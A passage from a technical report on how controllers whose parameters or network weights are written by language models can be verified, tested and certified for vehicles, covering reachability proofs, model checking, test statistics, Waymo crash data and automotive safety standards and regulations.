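Reachability analysis covers larger errors. The software starts with a set of states, computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach one cycle later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, no drive that begins in the starting set can reach one.

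The sets are larger than necessary because exact ones would be too complicated, and it is difficult to stop them from growing. Suppose an error lies between −1 and 1, and in each cycle the controller adds a correction of −0.5 times the error. After one cycle, the true range shrinks to ±0.5. Software that treats the error and the correction as separate ranges adds ±1 and ±0.5 and gets ±1.5. After ten cycles, it allows for errors of ±58, although the largest possible error is 0.001.

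Bound propagation avoids much of this by passing formulas through the network instead of ranges. For each layer, the software computes upper and lower bounds that are linear functions of the original inputs, so the error and its correction can cancel. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each separately, for example one case where a neuron is active and one where it is not.

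Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested a new method of this kind against five existing tools on a standard set of benchmarks. Two of them resemble driving:

| | Adaptive cruise control | Steering and speed of a simple car |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 1 layer of 500 neurons |
| Period covered | 5 s | 10 s |
| Requirement | keep a gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s of driving | reach a small target area |
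| New method | proved in 0.5 s | proved in 79 s |
| Other tools | 10 to 111 s, one inconclusive | 13 s to 4.5 hours, two inconclusive |

The main obstacle to verifying a steering network is the number of situations the proof must cover. Size matters less, since the cruise-control network has about 1,800 weights, seven times as many as the tractor's. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car starts between 30 and 30.2 m/s, at least 79 metres behind a car that then brakes. The required gap at that speed is about 52 metres, so the car starts with plenty of room. No tool certified the two hardest benchmarks, a drone with 12 state variables and a spacecraft that docks using a larger network. A proof for the tractor would have to cover every path it might follow and the nine steering commands still waiting to take effect. None of the vehicle studies described so far attempted such a proof for a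 network that a language model wrote.

### From five seconds to any length of trip

A cruise controller has to be safe for longer than five seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit by first proving a property of braking, then checking the network against it.

Suppose a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap is d, the closing speed is w, and the car can brake at B. It can still avoid a crash as long as d is greater than w²/(2B). If the controller accelerates at a for one cycle of length T, the car can still stop closing the gap in time if

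$$d - w\,T - \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,T^2 > \frac{(w + a\,T)^2}{2B}$$

With a gap of 10 metres, a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking of 6 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the controller may accelerate at up to 3.8 m/s², and it may always brake fully.

An engineer proves once, by the same reasoning as recursive feasibility in MPC, that any controller that obeys this rule is safe forever. The software then only has to show that the network obeys the rule for every gap and closing speed from which a crash is still avoidable, without tracking the car's motion over time. For cruise-control networks, Teuber and colleagues took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove this or list every region where a network broke the rule.

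Networks that perform well can still fail such a check. One that steered a simulated zeppelin in changing wind did very well on average, yet the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. In a third case, networks with 270 neurons advised pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and proved two safe. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions. In one of these regions, the network's advice to a climbing pilot was to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The analyses took from 17 minutes to almost five and a half hours, but usually found the first unsafe region within an hour.

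### Discrete decisions

Unlike steering, choosing whether to change lanes involves only a few options. If the number of possible situations is also finite, software can check all of them. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, did this for networks that two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote without gradient descent.

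The experiment used three small simulated environments: a slippery grid with holes, a taxi that has to refuel, and a stock market. Each language model received an environment's rules and a formal requirement, and returned all the weights of a network. A program called a model checker then followed every situation the network's choices could lead to and computed the probability of meeting the requirement. In all 18 runs, the first accepted network reached the highest probability that any policy could achieve.

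On the slippery grid, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 82% because of the ice, so even a verified network fails almost one time in five. For a vehicle, it would be important to know the computed probability, not just that the network was verified.

The most useful result came from a stricter requirement, that the taxi finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. In one DeepSeek run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose the best action in only 37.9% of possible situations. The software then showed the language model situations in which the network had chosen badly. The repaired network chose the best action in 98.4% of situations but met the requirement with probability 0.

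This can happen because accuracy counts every situation equally, including ones the taxi never gets into, while one bad choice on its usual route can ruin every trip. After the model checker detected the failure, one more repair brought the probability back to 1. The broken version would have passed a test that measured only how often a controller agrees with an expert.

The language models also made simpler mistakes. Of their 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, nearly always because a table of weights had a few too many or too few rows. Software caught all 40 before the model checker ran.

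The method needs a complete list of situations, and the largest of these environments had 16,496. Dividing the tractor's position error, heading error, wheel angle and requested angle into 100 steps each would give 100 million combinations. Model checking is therefore better suited to choosing between a few manoeuvres in a simplified traffic model than to continuous steering.

### What the proofs leave out

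Like the guarantees of an MPC, these proofs hold only for the equations they are based on. In the cruise-control study by Teuber and colleagues, the car ahead never brakes, and maximum braking is set to 100. If the unit is m/s², that is more than ten times what tyres can deliver. The example demonstrates the method, but its proof can't be used for a real car.

Small changes to the equations can also change the verification results. When Jain and colleagues halved the strength of one thruster, only one of the 20 docking designs from Astra's runs kept its certificate. In a second task, pursuing a moving target, their original equations left out how thrust shifts the craft within each one-second step. Including this effect multiplied the guaranteed capture radius of the six best designs by 2.9 to 4.7. One remedy is to check the same controller against several vehicle models, as *Reachability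 Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) does with a cruise-control network and three models of the car.

The proofs usually leave out perception. The cruise-control networks, for example, receive the true gap as a number. If the sensor in the braking example reports a gap of 10 metres when it is really 9.5, the controller accelerates at the permitted 3.8 m/s² for one cycle, and even full braking afterwards ends in a collision at about 2.4 m/s. A proof can allow for sensor error if the error has a known maximum size. Jain and colleagues showed that all 24 of the designs they rechecked remain certified with small measurement errors. For docking, the limit on these errors is between 2.5 and 4.8% of the tolerance. There is no such limit on the error when a camera misses a stopped lorry.

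Linear analysis also ignores saturation, the point at which an actuator or a tyre can deliver no more. In the steering example with gains of 0.1 and 1.04, the function V guarantees that the steering command never exceeds 30 degrees if the car starts parallel to its path and within about 1.2 metres of it. At 20 m/s, however, tyres that can sustain 8 m/s² of lateral acceleration begin to slide at a steering angle of 3 degrees, so the car must start within 13 cm of the path for the guarantee to hold. A car that starts further out may still return to its path, but this proof does not show that it will.

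More elaborate certificates can account for saturation. Jain and colleagues took the best docking design from each of 12 methods and added a thrust limit that the search had ignored. All but the classical optimiser's design kept a certificate, though the guaranteed docking times for those eleven were up to 2.2 times as long.

A proof can also establish the wrong requirement. Gross requested six taxi networks with finishing two jobs as the only requirement, and all six met it. However, two always broke the fuel rule at some point, and two always failed when the taxi had a third job. Similarly, a car controller that brakes to a standstill and stays there satisfies "never hit the vehicle ahead". No checker can determine whether a requirement expresses what people want, so an engineer has to write it and others have to review it. If the language model that writes the weights also writes the requirement,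 the same mistake about the task can end up in both.

### Verifying once or during the drive

If a language model writes the numbers before the drive, engineers have time for even the slowest of these checks. They can run an analysis overnight, review the requirement, and send the unsafe regions back to the model for another attempt. If the model revises the numbers while the car is moving, the check has to finish before the situation changes.

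| Check | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gains inside a rectangle proved in advance | four comparisons | practically none |
| New gains with their own Lyapunov function | milliseconds | less than a metre |
| Cruise-control network, next 5 seconds | 0.5 to 111 s | 15 m to 3.3 km |
| Cruise-control network, unlimited time | 47 to 300 s | 1.4 to 9 km |

Gains can be checked quickly enough to do it online, particularly as the language model takes seconds to answer. For networks, even a half-second check can be too slow. The proof in the cruise-control benchmark holds for starting speeds between 30 and 30.2 m/s. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² crosses that range in 0.2 seconds, so it would leave the range before the proof was ready. The software would have to start its analysis from every state the car could reach while the check runs, and larger sets make the analysis slower and less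 precise.

Analyzing a smaller network in place of the original can shorten the computation. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) reduces a cruise-control network from five layers of 20 neurons to two layers of 5 and adds an allowance for the difference between the two networks. This cut the computing time from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds. The allowance makes the result more cautious, so the software may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

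A check can produce a proof, a counterexample, or neither by the deadline. Akinwande and colleagues note that an inconclusive result doesn't mean the system is unsafe. The car should still reject the new numbers, because they haven't been proven safe. Before the drive, the language model can use a counterexample to correct the numbers, while an inconclusive result may only require a finer analysis.

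Changing to the new set also requires more than a proof for that set. When the change happens, the car must be inside the region that the proof covers, which in the steering example at 20 m/s could mean within 13 cm of its path. The controller must also wait a minimum time between changes, called the dwell time, unless the old and new sets share a Lyapunov function.

When the software rejects a parameter set, the car can keep its current one only under the conditions covered by that set's proof. Suppose the proof for the current gains covers speeds up to 15 m/s, and the car is about to join a motorway. If the new gains are not verified in time, the car has to stay below 15 m/s and off the motorway, or switch to a fallback controller that engineers have verified for higher speeds.

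## What testing can and cannot show

Unlike a proof, a test covers only the cases that someone runs, but it can use the real vehicle, including whatever the mathematical model of the vehicle leaves out. How much a series of successful tests shows depends mainly on how many there were.

### No failures on 512 paths

Suppose a controller fails on a share p of all paths. The chance that it completes n independent paths without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

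$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate after n independent tests with no failures. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20.

Language models wrote four tractor networks with simulation feedback, and three of them completed all 512 unseen paths. For these three, the rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/512, or about 0.6% of paths. Each path is 60 metres long and together they total 31 km, so the networks could still fail about once every 10 km, or once every 2.8 hours at the tractor's speed. The fourth network, Fable's repair, failed on one path. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the limit rises to 0.9%, so the test hardly distinguishes this network from the other three.

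These limits hold only for the same simulator and for paths drawn in the same way. According to Oksanen, the hardest case is a full reversal, where the path goes directly from the tightest left curve into the tightest right one, or from right to left. The test paths include full reversals only by chance. Each segment after the first has one of nine equally likely curvatures, so the 512 paths should contain about 100 full reversals. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate per reversal. In a field where every lane has ten full reversals, the tractor could fail on about a quarter of the lanes and still be consistent with the test results.

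The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Oksanen's limit was 2 metres off the path. With a limit of 85 cm, the space on each side of the car in the lane example above, Astra's repair and Fable's network from zero would each have failed at least once. Only Astra's network from zero, whose largest error was 60 cm, would still have had no failures.

The language model wrote a good network in two of the ten unsimulated repairs. The exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 2.5% to 56%. If the true rate were 2.5%, two or more successes in ten attempts would occur only one time in 40. If it were 56%, two or fewer would be equally rare. To show that the model succeeds at least 99% of the time, an engineer would need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure.

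### 275 million miles

Fatal crashes are much rarer than failures of a tractor network. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rate for human drivers in the United States as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. This distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to cover it. One death along the way would raise the distance to 435 million miles.

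The calculation comes from Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation. Their paper *Driving to Safety* (2016) concludes that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a company releases its cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since covered almost exactly this distance, though with paying passengers rather than in tests before release. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure means about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction is between 85% and 99% if the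 human rate is right. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference.

These are the company's own figures. The newest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present total. The update applies the same methods to later data.

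An independent study had similar results. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. They ran into other vehicles from behind 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often, which is some evidence that needless braking isn't causing many crashes in this fleet. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the difference varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small.

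Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites an insurance study, not yet peer-reviewed, that compared its cars with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, which weakens the objection considerably. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects instead that aggregate figures understate unusual failures. His point applies to any controller with a good average, as the tractor networks' largest errors showed.

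Even with this record, Waymo assesses each new software release separately before it goes on the road, rather than approving it based on past miles. The published figures pool all releases, and their latest update added 50 million miles. At that pace, the fleet would need more than five update periods to drive 275 million miles on one unchanged release.

### Every parameter set starts from zero

Test miles from different releases can't simply be added together. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini explains, in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A new parameter set breaks this assumption because it turns the same measurements into different commands, so it is in effect a new controller that has not yet been driven any miles.

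A new set of numbers that lies between two tested sets can be less safe than either. In the steering example discussed earlier, the mixed pair of gains became unstable at a lower speed than either of the original pairs. Test results carry over from one set to another only if something else, such as a proof for the whole range, limits how much the vehicle's behaviour can change in between.

When a language model writes a set of numbers before the drive, engineers can test those exact numbers. The model's error rate then no longer matters, and the test results stay valid after the supplier withdraws the model. If the model revises the numbers during the drive, engineers have to test the model itself, with its prompt and settings, together with the rule that accepts or rejects its answers.

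Suppose a share g of the generated sets is dangerous in the situation they are meant for, and the acceptance rule misses a share m of the dangerous ones. At one set every 5 seconds, or 720 per hour, the car loads

$$720 \times g \times m$$

dangerous sets per hour.

| Dangerous sets among those generated | Dangerous sets the rule misses | Average time between dangerous sets loaded |
|---|---|---|
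| 80% | 1% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 0.01% | 17 hours |
| 1% | 1% | 14 hours |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1,400 hours |

The 80% is the share of Fable's unsimulated repairs that failed, and the other figures are only illustrations. To show that g, the share of generated sets that are dangerous, is below 1%, engineers need about 300 generated sets with no dangerous one among them. To show that m, the share of dangerous sets the rule accepts, is below 0.01%, they need 30,000 dangerous sets, and the rule must reject them all. Engineers can produce dangerous sets on purpose, but these count only if they resemble the ones the language model writes. A rule that checks a sound proof would bring m close to zero for the proved property, and engineers could then focus their tests on whether the vehicle matches the model in the proof.

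The trials also have to be independent, and answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence of how the model answers other prompts. If a prompt leaves out the dead time, all 300 answers to it may have gains that are too high. A test with 30 answers to each of ten prompts is in some respects a sample of ten. The test prompts therefore need to cover, in realistic proportions, the speeds, loads, passenger requests and camera images that the car will encounter.

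### When the model changes

A controller with fixed numbers stays the same whatever happens to the language model that wrote them, but each new version of the model is a different generator of numbers. In one small example, Oksanen's quick check of Fable 5.2, the model's second repair had an average error of 16.8 cm in simulation, about the same as the 16.6 cm for an equally early repair by Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 was also asked whether each input raises or lowers the output of each hidden unit. It declined to answer where it was uncertain, and 98% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 93% for Fable 5.1.

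These results are reassuring but don't establish that the new version is at least as safe. Each network is a single sample, and Fable 5.2 had also switched to editing the old network instead of replacing it. Even a much larger check can miss a decline in safety. If the old version writes a dangerous set of numbers 1% of the time and the new one 2%, the new one has a 13% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure.

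A manufacturer that relies on online generation would therefore have to keep to one model version and repeat the generator tests before changing it. The manufacturer may not entirely control how long that version stays available. Oksanen notes that his sessions can be reproduced exactly only if the suppliers keep both models available.

### Choosing the best of 25

In the tractor sessions, Oksanen picked the best of 25 proposals by testing them all on the same 64 paths, which makes the winner look better than it is.

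Suppose all 25 proposals are equally poor and each fails on 5% of paths. Each has a 3.8% chance (0.95⁶⁴) of completing all 64 paths by luck. If the proposals' luck is independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 62%. An engineer who saw only the winning proposal would see no failures in 64 paths and apply the rule of three, although the winner is no better than the rest. Real proposals resemble one another and drive the same paths, so the chance would be lower than 62%, but selecting the winner would still make it look more reliable than it is.

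Testing a network on paths that played no part in its selection removes the bias. A network that fails on 5% of paths has practically no chance of completing all 512 such paths. Oksanen also kept a third set of 256 paths for choosing among the runs of gradient descent, so that the 512 were not used until the end. If an engineer sends the results on the final set back to the language model and asks for another attempt, that set becomes part of the selection, and the next test needs new paths.

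### Looking for rare events

Most driving is uneventful, so random driving finds failures slowly. Engineers can instead simulate dangerous situations and account for how rare they are. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 1,000 km. After 3,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate is one per 1,000 cut-ins, or one per million kilometres from this cause. Ordinary driving would take 3 million kilometres to establish the same limit.

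*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates an overall accident rate from 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each, less than half an hour of driving in total. A driving system passes or fails each case, and each case is weighted by how much real driving it represents. An accident rate for billions of miles therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of cases and weights.

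Waymo similarly reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Collections of rare driving events contain dangers that people already know about. A controller with bad gains can fail where no human driver would, for example by swinging out of its lane on an empty straight road at 70 km/h. No list of past crashes would include that case, and a method that picks cases where earlier controllers failed would probably miss it too. Simulating rare events reduces the test driving needed, but it can't replace testing each new set of gains across a broad range of speeds, delays, loads and road surfaces.

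### Hardware, tracks and real traffic

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer, and often the real steering actuator, runs with a simulated vehicle. The test reveals errors that can't occur in a pure simulation, such as late messages, a wrong unit at an interface or an actuator that is slower than its data sheet. For the tractor, Oksanen measured a dead time of 0.43 seconds and a lag of 0.73 seconds and rounded them to 0.45 and 0.75 for the simulation. He also rewrote the network's calculation in another programming language for the tractor's computer. The rounding is probably harmless, but a mistake in the rewriting could have reversed a sign, and a test on the real hardware would find it without moving the tractor.

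Testing on real hardware is slow because the hardware runs in real time. On a single test rig, the 512 paths would take 8.5 hours for one network and over 100 days for 300 networks. These tests also still simulate the tyres, the ground and usually the sensors.

A track test adds effects that a simulation leaves out, but it allows few repetitions. In the field at Freising, each of the language models' networks drove 213 metres of measured lanes. Even with no failures, that distance gives an upper limit of 14 failures per kilometre, which is too high to be useful. The run was still valuable because it revealed the sideways drift on the slope, which was missing from the simulation. On a track, engineers can also raise the speed in small steps and stop at the first sign of a growing swing, which lets them approach a stability limit without crossing it by much.

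New parameters can also run in the background while another controller drives. The software records the commands they would have produced without sending them to the actuators. When a language model generates the parameters, this is the best source of realistic prompts, which include real weather, passengers and text in front of the camera. These tests can show how often the model's answers are late, malformed or out of range, and how often the acceptance rule rejects them.

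Running new parameters in the background while a proven controller drives can't show whether the new parameters would keep the car stable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and a good controller with a lateral gain of 0.025 keeps it within 5 cm of its line. At a 5 cm offset, that controller steers by 0.07 degrees. Background parameters with a lateral gain of 0.1 and a second gain of 1.04 would steer by 0.29 degrees. The difference looks trivial, but at this speed those parameters would make the car swing out of control if its steering responded 0.2 seconds late. The test doesn't reveal the swing because the car never carries out the background commands. Engineers can instead start a simulation from a recorded situation and let the new parameters drive, but the simulator must then predict how other road users would react to movements that never took place, so the result is only as good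 as the simulator.

### Separating the language model from its protective layers

A test of unchecked parameters is still missing. It would have to run in simulation, and it would vary the source of the numbers independently of which protective layers are active.

| Source of the numbers | Purpose in the test |
|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | The unchecked case |
| Language model with simulation results | Shows how much feedback helps |
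| Optimisation program with the same number of simulations | Shows whether the language model is better than ordinary search |
| One set tuned by an engineer | Represents present practice |
| Random numbers within the permitted ranges | Shows what the layers achieve by themselves |

The test runs each source once with all layers off, once with all of them on, and once with each layer alone. With all layers off, the software must load whatever numbers it receives, with no ranges, clipping, fixed penalties, command caps, monitor or second attempt after a bad answer. The tyre and actuator limits stay because they are part of the vehicle.

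With invented results, the share of parameter sets that cause at least one dangerous failure might look like this:

| | Layers off | Layers on |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20% | 0.5% |
| Engineer's method | 5% | 0.5% |
| Random numbers | 90% | 0.6% |

In the right-hand column, random numbers do almost as well as the language model's and the engineer's, so the safety comes from the layers. Reporting only that column would make the language model look as safe as an engineer, but the left-hand column shows that it writes dangerous sets four times as often as the engineer's method does. To fill the engineer's row, engineers would have to tune a new set for each vehicle, just as the language model does. If the right-hand column also showed a clear difference, the parameters would matter even behind the layers, as Terrosi and colleagues' work on monitors suggests they can.

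How much the test can show depends on its scenarios, which should include braking as well as steering, and speeds up to the highest in the operational design domain. The dead time, load and friction should vary from vehicle to vehicle. Half the prompts should state the dead time and half should omit it, to measure how often the model assumes a vehicle without delay. Another group should reverse the usual sign convention for steering and say so in the prompt, to show whether the model follows the stated convention or the usual one. The experimenters should test all sources on the same vehicles and scenarios, and define a dangerous failure in advance, as Oksanen defined success before the ten unsimulated repairs.

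Tests should count errors by parameter set. A bad set that crashes in 400 of 500 scenarios is one error by the language model, not 400. If 5% of one source's sets are dangerous and 10% of another's are, a test needs roughly 430 sets from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Oksanen's unsimulated test, the closest to this design so far, used ten sets from one source and kept its fixed limits on steering rate and angle active.

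The half of the test that runs without protective layers should stay in simulation. A track test would still need a safety driver and a speed limit, so the car would not be fully unprotected.

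## What standards, regulators and a safety case would require

A manufacturer that has bounds, proofs and test results still has to convince people outside the design team that the controller is safe. Industry standards describe how engineers should build that evidence, and regulations determine whether the vehicle may go on sale. The requirements of both differ greatly depending on whether the language model writes numbers in an office or in a moving car.

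### Integrity levels for braking and steering

ISO 26262, the main international standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers harm caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the harm (S, up to 3), how often the driving situation occurs (E, up to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C, up to 3). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a table for this, but adding the ratings gives the same result if all three are at least 1. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

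The ratings below are illustrations, not figures from the standard:

| Hazard | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car swings out of its lane at 72 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Braking too weak, driver supervising | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Braking too weak, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

Weak braking gets a higher level when there is no driver, because nobody can press the pedal. A controllability rating of 2 means between 90% and 99% of drivers would avoid the harm. A rating of 1 would be too optimistic, since braking that is slightly too gentle looks normal at first.

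The level also applies to the numbers in the controller. ISO 26262 treats gains as calibration data, for which engineers have to specify valid values, units and any dependencies between values. The software must also detect unintended changes. An engineer who specified the dependencies properly would catch the mixed pair of steering gains that became unstable above 6 m/s, although each gain was within its own range. (Tractors have a separate standard, ISO 25119.)

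### Confidence in a development tool

For every development tool, ISO 26262 has engineers judge whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the vehicle, and how likely they are to catch that error. A language model that writes gains could obviously introduce a fault, so the required level of confidence depends on the checks that come after it:

| Chance of catching the tool's errors | Tool confidence level | What the manufacturer must do |
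|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | No qualification of the tool |
| Medium | 2 | Qualify the tool |
| Low or unknown | 3 | Qualify the tool with the strictest methods |

If nobody checks the gains, the language model is at tool confidence level 3 under ISO 26262. For an ASIL D function, the standard most strongly recommends validating such a tool or using one whose supplier developed it to a safety standard. Suppliers don't develop general-purpose language models that way. Validating one would also be hard, because ten answers to the same prompt varied widely in the tractor study.

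The practical route is to check the output so thoroughly that the language model needs no qualification. The checking software must then be qualified instead, because a defect in it, like the two that reviewers found in the spacecraft proof software, could let a dangerous set of numbers through. A small proof checker is much easier to qualify than a language model.

An experiment at Volvo Cars shows how far a simulator alone falls short of these requirements. Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, had GPT-4 write controllers for an emergency lane change. A simulator ran each controller through seven scenarios, including one in which a car cuts in 0.4 seconds ahead and immediately brakes. Software turned the results into a written report, which GPT-4 used to correct the controller once.

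Twenty fresh starts and 20 corrections produced 40 versions, and the 26th was the first to pass all seven scenarios. Six of the corrections either didn't run or crashed in some scenarios, and five of the other 14 improved the result. The software compared the versions and kept the better ones, so a bad correction did no lasting damage.

The seven scenarios used to select the winning controller were also described in the feedback, so passing them is weak evidence that the controller would handle a new one. Seven scenarios are also too few to show that the checks have a high chance of catching errors, and Nouri and colleagues don't claim that. They propose the method for early concept work, before the reviews, verification and validation that the safety standards require. The 11 experts they interviewed at two carmakers all found the tool useful or very useful. All of them also agreed that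 language models can misunderstand specialist terms, and they reported this happening with terms from the safety standard ISO 21448.

### A language model on board

A language model that changes parameters during the drive is part of the vehicle's software rather than a development tool, and by default the integrity level of the steering or braking function applies to it. There is no accepted method for building a language model to ASIL D.

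ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a safety requirement between independent components. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM (ordinary quality management). Only the last option is realistic, because a language model can't reach level B either. The language model then needs only QM, provided that another component meets the requirement at level D on its own. A runtime monitor with a fallback controller could be that component.

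The components must be independent in practice, so they cannot share a camera or power supply. The language model's software must also be unable to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time. The components still share the tyres, so bad controller gains can use up the grip that the fallback needs.

### Harm without a fault

In the steering example that became unstable at 60 km/h, every component worked as designed. If the specification had required stability up to 130 km/h with 0.2 seconds of dead time, the gains would have violated it, and ISO 26262 would treat them as a systematic fault. If the specification did not cover delay, the instability was not a malfunction.

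ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, deals with harm from incomplete specifications, performance limits and foreseeable misuse. Engineers search for conditions that trigger such harm, then change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive. For an on-board language model, the triggers include text on the road, passengers' requests and late answers. Nobody could list every sentence that might cause harm, so a safety case is stronger if it relies on limiting what any answer can do than if it relies on anticipating every input.

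ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It would apply to a steering network or an on-board language model, but hardly to a plain feedback law whose gains a language model chose, because no AI remains in the car. It is harder to apply to a network whose weights a language model wrote from scratch, because much of the specification concerns training data and this network has none. The manufacturer would have to rely more heavily on proofs and tests of the network itself.

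UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that work without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't prescribe a technology, so a manufacturer could in principle include a language model. The argument also has to cover maintenance and updates, and the manufacturer has to measure, once the product is in use, whether the argument's assumptions still hold.

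None of these four standards is a law. Manufacturers follow them largely because regulators, customers and courts accept them as evidence of good practice.

### The rules in late 2026

Many countries approve each type of vehicle before sale, using regulations that they agree on at the United Nations. The UN regulations that the European Union votes for become part of its approval system, and an EU Council decision describes them as binding on the Union. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect.

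| Rule | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN R13, R13-H and R79 | Braking and steering | Binding where countries apply them |
| UN R171 | Driver assistance | Binding where countries apply it |
| UN R156 | Software updates | Binding where countries apply it |
| UN R185 | Automated driving systems | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems | Needs national rules to take effect |
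| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Binding in the EU |
| EU AI Act | AI in general | Binding, but reaches vehicles mostly through vehicle law |
| US federal safety standards | Brakes, stability control and other equipment | Binding |
| US guidance on automated driving | Safety cases, testing and other topics | Voluntary, under revision |

The braking and steering regulations apply no matter who or what chose the controller's numbers, but they don't cover much of its behaviour. Under R13-H, a car has to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres when a test driver presses the pedal. Passing this test shows that the brakes are strong enough, but it doesn't show that a controller will apply them in time. R79 gives more protection against badly chosen gains because it limits the sideways acceleration of lane-keeping systems in cars to 3 m/s².

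Regulators are adapting these rules to vehicles without drivers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists French and British drafts for the braking regulations in *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Its *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 93 proposed amendments to existing regulations.

R171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate under a driver's supervision. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems support the driver but don't replace them. Protection therefore depends partly on the driver, who reacts slowly. Some AI systems fit this regulation badly. According to slides on CIRCABC, the European Commission's document site, a single large network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands may be impossible to hold to specific limits or test repeatably. The slides cite Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology,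 but the manufacturer must show at least an equivalent level of safety.

The most important new text is R185, on vehicles that drive themselves. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

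R185 sets few fixed tests and relies mainly on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and monitoring in service. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver", a phrase from the draft (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Virtual tests count only if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible (UN News, 2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles, but not tractors.

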